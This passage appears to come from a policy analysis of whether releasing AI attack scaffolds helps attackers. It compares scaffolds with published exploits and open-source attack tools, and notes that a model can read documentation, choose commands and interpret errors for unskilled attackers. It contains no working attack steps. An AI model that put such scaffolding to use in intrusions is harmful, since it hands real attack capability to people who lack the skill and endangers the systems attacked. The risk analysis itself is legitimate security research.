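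The increase doesn't measure the effect of publishing an exploit, though. Disclosure can quickly bring a description of the flaw, a patch and working attack code, and attackers can often work out an exploit from the description and patch. The study also has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so it can't show how many attacks would have happened anyway.

A published exploit works against one flaw and becomes less useful as people patch their machines. A scaffold can still be used against other flaws after one is patched, but its advantage shrinks when plain agents improve. An exploit also works for anyone who can run it, whereas a scaffold needs a capable model, and the developer of a commercial model can refuse requests or close the attacker's account.

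Scaffolds resemble whole attack tools more than they resemble single exploits. In *The OST Map* (2020), Litvak traced 129 open-source attack tools through malware samples and reports of real attacks. Criminals and state groups had adopted many of them, especially code for hiding a program inside another process and for controlling a machine remotely. Like the server that ran CyberStrikeAI, this is evidence that attackers used the tools, but it doesn't show what they would have done without them.

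Litvak also found that attackers rarely adopted tools that required deeper understanding. Complexity therefore seems to have limited how much past releases helped people with little skill. That limit may be weaker for scaffolds, because the model can read the documentation, choose the commands and interpret the errors for the user.
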